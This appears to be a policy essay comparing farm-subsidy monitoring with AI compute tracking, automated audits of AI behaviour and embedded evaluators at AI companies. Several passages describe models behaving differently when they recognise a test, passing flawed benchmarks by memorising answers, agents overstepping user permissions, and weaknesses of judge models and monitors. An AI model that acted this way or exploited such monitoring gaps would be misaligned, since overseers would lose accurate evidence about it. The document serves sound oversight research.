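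Comparing two independent detection methods can also help investigators estimate how many violations they miss. Suppose chip logs reveal 8 violations and whistleblowers report 6, with 4 on both lists. The logs caught 4 of the whistleblowers' 6 cases, which suggests that they catch about two-thirds of all violations. The total would then be about 12, of which investigators know 10. With so few cases the estimate is very rough, and it would be too low if some violators, perhaps the worst ones, are careful enough to escape both methods.

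Criminal charges and press investigations have exposed more than ten chip-smuggling schemes, but nobody knows how much smuggling remains hidden. The CSET team therefore simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. According to Tavenner, physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result supports using pings for routine checks and inspections as a follow-up, but it depends on the range of assumptions the team chose, and it can't show how much smuggling the pings would stop.

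Huizenga's amendment would require yearly assessments of the tracking methods for a few years, including what it would cost smugglers to defeat them on a large scale. It doesn't require inspectors to visit a random sample of the chips that passed the location check. Such visits would be the closest thing to the EU's quality assessment and would probably be worth the money. Chips can stay in the wrong place for years, so an inspector can still find out whether a location ping was right, whereas a finished training run is much harder to reconstruct.

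### Answering an accusation without giving away secrets

The Irish system works partly because a farmer can correct a mistaken notice by sending a photo. An AI company would need an equally simple way to explain itself when it is wrongly flagged, and so would a customer whose chip doesn't respond to a ping.

Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department could require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Companies would first get a "reasonable time" to check or repair the tracking. An inconclusive result would be enough for the department to require a report, whereas Ireland doesn't tell farmers about their yellow parcels. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage showing that the report was compulsory in the version a House committee approved in March.

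The number of reports could be a problem. If a million exported chips are in use and 0.1% of them fail the check each month because of faults or network trouble, there would be 1,000 reports a month. The US Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would need about ten extra government employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Each would have to handle about five reports per working day, on top of writing the regulations and processing licence applications. Allowing time for repairs would probably remove many of these cases, so the length of that period matters a great deal.

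A wrong report should do limited damage. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a "kill switch" that could disable a chip, so a failed ping would lead to questions rather than a shutdown. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said of the bill's 2025 version that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. But the amendment contains no appeal procedure of its own for a foreign customer. The seller would have to defend the customer, or decide it was easier to stop selling to them.

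Training runs raise a harder problem, because the evidence that would clear a company may be its most valuable secret. Shavit's plan uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but any change to the file produces a different hash. A developer could hand over the hash of a training transcript at the time of the run, so that in a later dispute an inspector could confirm that the developer hadn't altered the transcript. The inspector would still need a way to check the transcript's contents. A data centre that both sides trust could help by repeating parts of the training and releasing only the verdict.

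If the flagged job was a secret simulation of a nuclear weapon, the government that ran it could prove that it wasn't training an AI model by sending the code to the trusted data centre, but it would probably refuse. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. They regard the conflict between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements.

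A verifier then has to decide how to treat a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear control, or an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. This resembles the EU's rule on missing photos, except that states can negotiate the procedure before they sign. But honest operators lose records too. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to save a usable log in a given year, the agreement would need another way to fill 1,000 gaps, perhaps from the logs of neighbouring chips.

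The farmers' right to correct a claim could apply in part to AI developers. A developer who reported too few operations by mistake should be able to fix the report without a penalty. But nobody can undo a forbidden training run, and deleting the model helps only if nobody has copied it. The verifier would therefore have to send its warnings early. For example, it could easily message a developer whose declared run has used 80% of its limit after six weeks. Shavit's inspections would cover the past few months, so they could come too late for such warnings unless someone read the records during the run.

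### Fields and data centres compared

The differences between the two cases mostly make compute monitoring harder.

| | Farm subsidies | Large-scale AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is monitored | Millions of farmers | A small number of companies and states |
| Undeclared activity | Earns no payment, so it rarely matters | The most obvious way to break a rule |
| What the evidence reveals | Crops that any passer-by can see | Trade and military secrets |
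| Cost of one miss | Usually a modest payment | Possibly a dangerous model that people can copy |
| Main pressure to comply | The agency can refuse to pay | Fines, or the loss of access to chips |

With only a dozen subjects, a verifier can learn each company's habits, but the subjects are powerful. If it wrongly accuses a large country, that country may leave the agreement, whereas farm monitoring continues when a wrongly accused farmer appeals. The verifier might respond by demanding so much proof that it never accuses anyone. The other parties would also watch for favouritism, but they couldn't detect it statistically with so few subjects.

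States are also a different kind of adversary from farmers who forget to mow. Shavit wanted a system that would withstand government hackers. Farm monitoring has not tested this, since no country tried to break the Sentinel satellites to protect its farmers.

The lack of a subsidy matters because refusing to pay is a convenient penalty. It needs no court, and its size automatically matches the false claim. Without it, a verifier has to rely on fines. If a forbidden model is worth $10 billion to a company and the two-stage review catches it 81% of the time, the earlier deterrence formula requires a fine of more than about $2.3 billion. If the chance of catching it is 50%, the fine has to be more than $10 billion. A government might be able to impose that on a company but hardly on another government. The formula also counts only the violator's gain, and the harm to everyone else could be much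 larger.

Access to chips could partly play the role that subsidies play for farmers, by giving customers a reason to cooperate with monitoring. Huizenga's amendment asks the Commerce Department to consider whether it could allow exports to more countries if the chips have tracking built in. A customer who wants to buy more chips later would then have a reason to answer questions now. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how foreign buyers use their chips could replace some blanket export bans. The incentive is weaker for a country that makes its own chips, and it disappears if smuggled chips are easy to get.

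Having few large sites also keeps the number of inspectors small. Suppose 50 data centres can train the largest models and each has five resident inspectors. The whole system then needs 250 people, fewer than many farm agencies employ. This depends on training staying concentrated in large sites. Harack and colleagues assumed, as a precaution, that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over several small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If 2,000 sites then needed monitoring, the same arrangement would take 10,000 inspectors, and random visits would have to replace most of the resident inspectors.

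Chip production is a more durable advantage, because a small data centre needs the same kinds of chips as a large one. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a verifier could record each chip at the factory, before a reseller can lose track of it. Farm agencies have no comparable point at which to register land. But a chip registry started in 2027 would reliably cover only new chips, and would not include the 450,000 that smugglers are thought to have brought into China in two years. Until those chips wear out or become obsolete, their owners can keep using them without a verifier knowing where they are.

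## Auditing AI systems automatically

A chip registry can help show that a company trained a large model, but not whether the model will use someone else's password to finish a job. To check whether a model follows a rule about behaviour, a verifier has to put it in situations where it could break the rule and record what it does. Software, including other AI models, now does much of this work.

### From a written rule to a report

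Suppose a rule forbids an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) from using another person's login. An automated audit turns that rule into test cases. In one, the agent has to update a customer database, its own login fails, and a colleague's password is in a shared folder. The software runs the agent through dozens of variations and saves a transcript of each. A grader checks every transcript against the rule, and the report gives the failure rate and the worst examples.

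In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing AI models. A researcher describes in plain language what to investigate, and an "auditor" model makes up a scenario and talks to the model under test over many turns. A "judge" model then scores each transcript for problems such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones. In a first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. It has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That makes Petri a little more independent, since Anthropic's own models are among those it tests.

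Farm monitoring records what farmers did on their own land, whereas Petri records what a model did in scenes that another model invented, so it can miss a failure that none of those scenes brings out. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, found this in joint work with OpenAI, which it cites in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

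If a rule is exact, an ordinary program can check it instead of a model, and many tests of coding ability work that way. But somebody first has to translate the rule into code. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow the written policies of software projects, using 823 automatic checks that each stand for one rule. Two people examined a sample of 150 checks and agreed on 141. On average they accepted 87% (95% confidence interval 82% to 92%), so roughly 100 of the 823 checks probably don't test their intended rule. Neither rater maintains the projects, and the maintainers might have been stricter.

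If a rule is badly translated into an automated check, an AI agent that fails the check will fail it every time. Bovens and Zouridis described the same problem in Dutch student grants, where one programmer's reading of a rule affected every student.

### How often graders agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge model by having people grade some of the same transcripts. Agreement between the model and the people ranges from excellent to poor, and some of the samples are tiny.

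*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) looks for agents that do more than their users allowed. It uses three judge models, each of which looks for one kind of overstepping. For each judge, a person regraded ten transcripts without knowing the judge's verdicts. Two of the judges matched the person on every case the person could decide, and the third matched on seven of ten. A judge that is wrong one time in five would still get ten random cases right about 11% of the time, so the sample could reveal a badly broken judge but not measure its error rate. Its designers claim no more than that. They attribute the three disagreements to the person misreading the instructions. They may be right, but the comparison is a weak test of the judge if disagreements are treated as the person's mistakes.

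*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports a larger check, on a platform for analysing brain scans. People graded a random 20% of the judges' results by hand, 272 items, and confirmed 261 of them (96%). In the other eleven, the two grades differed by one step on the scale, and the judges were usually stricter. Of these examples, this one is closest to the EU's recheck of farm parcels, because the sample was random.

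Other graders did much worse. *VeeReview* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer of code changes that failed to reach the 80% agreement with human raters that the researchers had promised in advance to require. The raters also disagreed with each other too often to serve as a standard, so it is unclear how many of their disagreements with the software were due to its errors. Compared with the labels the raters finally settled on, the software wrongly withheld credit from 38% of the human-written changes but only 23% of those written by AI. In that sample, this would have made AI look about 20 percentage points better against humans than it was.

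Taking a majority vote among several judge models doesn't solve the problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judge models correlated with each other at 0.53 (where 1 is perfect), but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with people. Both gave higher marks than people did. If a high mark means "compliant", a lenient judge misses violations, and a second lenient judge will confirm the mistakes. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used a panel of three larger judges, whose agreement ranged from 0.63 for harmful requests to 0.75 for flattery, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two of the three agreed closely with each other and less with the third, but that doesn't show which of them a careful person would agree with.

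The subtitle of that last paper points to another source of error, which is that the auditor model's background information can affect what it elicits from the tested model. Sometimes the auditor refused its role, so the panel had no transcripts for some combinations. These gaps are like cloudy days in satellite monitoring, and an audit report should list them as inconclusive instead of leaving them out.

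### Correct answers that failed the test

The best-documented false alarms in automated grading come from SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill made up of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model is given the code and a description of the fault, and writes a fix without access to the tests that grade it. In 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had three experts review each problem to remove those with unfair tests.

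OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One project's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it gave the function any other name. In another 26, the tests also checked for things nobody had asked for. One problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

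The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems the model had struggled with, not to the whole test. But the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16% of the full set is flawed, even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound. Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. All 82 flawed problems had passed a review by three experts per problem.

A model that wrote a correct fix for every problem might therefore have scored only about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so scores had little room left to rise. Some models passed flawed tests anyway because they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning shows that it remembered the name of a setting from a later version of the software.

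The same tests also let through fixes that people would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what wrote them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this strictness, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests weren't good enough to adopt. Some were badly written, and others broke different code or didn't solve the problem.

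METR also had maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, and the tests had rejected a good fix in only one of 27 problems. This result may be compatible with OpenAI's, though the two seem to conflict. A bad test does no harm if the fix is wrong anyway, and METR didn't concentrate on the problems where strong models kept failing. With only 27 cases, the true rate could also be several times higher. A test's false alarm rate can rise as models improve, because more of the fixes it rejects are right.

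In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice later in the year, after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken too. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. The best pass rate was 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so at least one model must have passed broken tasks. This can happen when a test is too lax or a model guesses what the test requires.

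These errors are a nuisance for a developer comparing two products. If a law had set a minimum score, they would have caused both wrong refusals and wrong approvals, and nobody would have noticed for about eighteen months.

### Letting software do the compliance work

Some lawyers want to give automated audits a bigger role in regulation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, starts with the cost of following rules. California estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion to initially comply with its consumer privacy law. AI could do many of the tasks that AI rules require, including testing for dangerous abilities, searching for security holes, monitoring incidents and reporting to the regulator. As AI improves, complying with a given rule should get cheaper. The two co-authors say they usually disagree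 about how much to regulate AI, but automation gives them something to agree on.

Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", in which lawmakers pass a rule now that takes effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a law would fine anyone who exports, without permission, the weights of a model that cost more than $10 million to train and makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that a tool can identify which models are covered, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a price of at most $10,000 per model. The tool would also have to be available to every affected company and produce a summary that people can review.

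A tool with these numbers would make a good filter. Suppose 1,000 models are expensive enough to be included and five of them are dangerous. The tool would very probably flag all five, along with about ten harmless models, at a total cost of $10 million. Specialists could easily examine all fifteen. But about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, so the tool shouldn't make the final decision.

Proving the 1% miss rate would be much harder. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than one dangerous model in a hundred, the Secretary would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. There aren't 300 different dangerous models to try it on. Testers could retrain existing models to make them dangerous, but a tool that recognises those might still miss a new kind. The Secretary would have to either wait indefinitely or accept weaker evidence than the law seems to require.

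The paper acknowledges that the trigger could come too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools do, that the savings would be hard to measure, and that some costs won't fall at all. For example, software can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release, although it can easily check that the wait was observed.

A second proposal is to inspect companies less often, or presume that they complied, if they use an approved tool. Companies that fed the tool false information would lose this protection. The EU similarly let countries drop on-the-spot checks for conditions that satellites monitor. In both cases, fewer inspections mean fewer chances to find out that the tool is wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that many properties of the most capable models are hard to verify even for their developers, and that developers' own reports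 can't replace outside oversight. A company can automate the paperwork about a property even if no one can measure it.

The paper also explicitly suggests favouring policy proposals that are easier to automate, whereas there is no documented case of a government adapting a farm rule to suit satellite monitoring. Favouring the easier rule makes sense when two rules protect people equally well. The risk is that a rule nobody can automate, such as "don't release a model that you have good reason to think unsafe", will come to seem old-fashioned.

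The table applies the question to duties that the EU's AI Act puts on companies offering the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Duty | What software can check | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data | That it exists and has every heading | Whether it leaves out something important |
| Test the model, including with hostile inputs | That the tests ran, and the scores | Whether they were the right tests for this model |
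| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Dates, and known types of fault in the logs | Whether an incident was serious |
| Protect the model against theft | Access settings and login records | Whether guards and staff are reliable |
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks | That the promised safeguards are switched on | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

In the last row, the software checks little that matters. For a monitored farm condition such as mowing, software checks most of what matters, which is why farm agencies could automate so much of the monitoring.

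### Who checks the checker

An automated audit could include a recheck like the EU's yearly recheck of parcels. It would need to cover the tests as well as the judge's verdicts, because most of the problems with SWE-bench Verified were in its tests.

The people doing the recheck would first compare a sample of the coded rules with their legal text, as the two raters did with the 150 policy checks. Next they would take a sample of the test cases and check whether a well-behaved model could pass them. They would regrade transcripts only after these two checks, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and report false alarms and misses separately. Rerunning part of the audit with different background information for the auditor model would show how much that information affects the result.

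As with parcels and computing jobs, regrading a random sample would measure false alarms far more easily than misses. Staging violations would measure the misses, and this is much easier with transcripts than in data centres or on farms, where it could mean asking farmers to plough up protected grassland. A team could write 200 transcripts in which an agent uses a colleague's password, mix them with the real ones, and count how many the judge catches.

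The people doing the recheck also need to agree on how to apply the rule. An inspector can settle whether a meadow is mown, but two people may read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model "manipulated" the user. The raters of the 150 policy checks agreed 94% of the time, partly because each check came with the exact sentence it was meant to enforce. VeeReview's raters had to make looser judgements and often disagreed. An assessment should begin with two people independently grading the same sample. If they disagree on a fifth of the cases, the regulator should rewrite the rule before blaming the software.

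Who draws the sample matters most. The error figures for the tools above come from the people who built them. To their credit, they published some unflattering results, but a company whose product depends on a good figure has less reason to do so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported two further obstacles raised by Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI platform Hugging Face. Evaluators use such different methods that their results are hard to compare, and repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. Changing the software around a model can also change the outcome, so the assessor would have to test the complete system that customers use.

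The sample should also include real use. Farm agencies sample land that farmers have claimed subsidies for, but audit transcripts contain only invented scenarios. A company could let an outside assessor randomly sample records of what its models did inside the company, which would raise fewer privacy problems than sampling customers' conversations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have begun to get this kind of access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would have employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners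 that regulators station inside banks.

METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how important the last condition is. The report assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

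When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the removals, Anthropic refused to hand over the full version. White (2026), who heads its business in the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter of 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee can read that Anthropic's models are probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and that AI probably explains most of the acceleration, but it has to trust METR about the reasons.

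OpenAI followed in November, naming four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's. The terms for three of these arrangements differ considerably.

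| | People or time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Like the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require removals in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI may request removals, and has to confirm what employees say unless Apollo can prove it another way |
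| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may request removals, and Transluce may publish no results on models used only inside the company |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI turned down, and can send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

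Assessors have good reasons to work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. A dangerous model may do its damage earlier, while only the company is using it. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use and what staff do after an alarm. Test questions would not reveal these things, but an assessor who talks to engineers every day might find them out.

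But evaluators inside the companies have the weaknesses of resident inspectors, and the safeguards are weak. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for similar work, and both expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company itself says pooled or government money would be better. The reform that made auditors in Gujarat more honest also included central funding.

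Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. Still, METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing, which a captured evaluator would have had reason to play down.

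Unlike random inspections, these arrangements let companies know where the assessors will look, because the subject is agreed beforehand. Apollo Research wants to make that a strength. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them wrong. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including that models haven't tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. Like a farmer's declaration, these claims give inspectors something definite to check. But a company might leave out the claim it is least sure of, so evaluators should be able to add a few of their own and pick some records at random.

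### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models without needing an invitation. The heaviest duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. If these aren't enough to tell whether the company complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An evaluation therefore needs a reason, and the Act has no general programme of random checks like the one for farms. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface, and to its source code. Afterwards, it can ask the company to comply, to reduce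 a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, more than a year's turnover, for one with €10 million. The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

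Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then go to the EU's courts, normally within two months, and the judges may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. There is no cheap intermediate step like the Irish Agriculture Appeals Office. A large developer can afford to go to court, but a start-up that received a wrong verdict from a judge model might not be able to.

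A company that saw only its score could make little use of the right to reply. To show that a test rejects correct answers, the company needs to see the test, its own model's transcripts and the grader's instructions, as the engineers did when they found the `get_annotation` problem. The Commission would also need error figures for its grader that it could defend in court.

### Should a developer get a warning first?

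EU farmers can correct a claim after a satellite warning and pay no penalty. The AI Act has a similar process but leaves more to the Commission's discretion. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding a measure. If the company offers to reduce a large-scale risk, the Commission may make that offer binding and close the matter. The company has no right to this, and a fine for past conduct remains possible.

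The case for a warning is stronger for AI than for farms in one respect, because most of a judge model's accusations may be false if violations are rare, and a developer can often clear one up in an afternoon by explaining a transcript. Developers will also be more willing to share their own bad results if an honest mistake doesn't cost them 3% of turnover. Regulators need those results, since developers usually find problems first.

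A regulator that forgives every corrected mistake no longer deters violations, whether by farmers who overclaim or by AI developers. A developer could skip expensive safety work, wait for the audit, and fix only what the audit found. The regulator would also not know how often models break the rule when nobody has warned the developer, unless it recorded the results before correction.

The biggest loss is that sharing failed test cases can weaken the test itself. A farmer warned about an unmown meadow has to mow it, but a developer who receives the failed cases can train the model to pass them, and it may still behave as badly in slightly different ones. This can easily happen even by accident. OpenAI's audit found that every leading model it checked could recall answers or wording from SWE-bench Verified, which raised their scores without improving their programming ability.

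A regulator could tell the developer which rule the model broke and show a few typical transcripts, so the developer can object. It would keep the other test cases secret and use fresh ones for the retest. The developer could have, say, 30 days to respond before release, with no fine for a mistake it hadn't hidden. That offer shouldn't cover false statements to the regulator or a model already in use. A farmer's wrong claim does no harm until the agency pays it, but people may already have used a released model to hurt someone.
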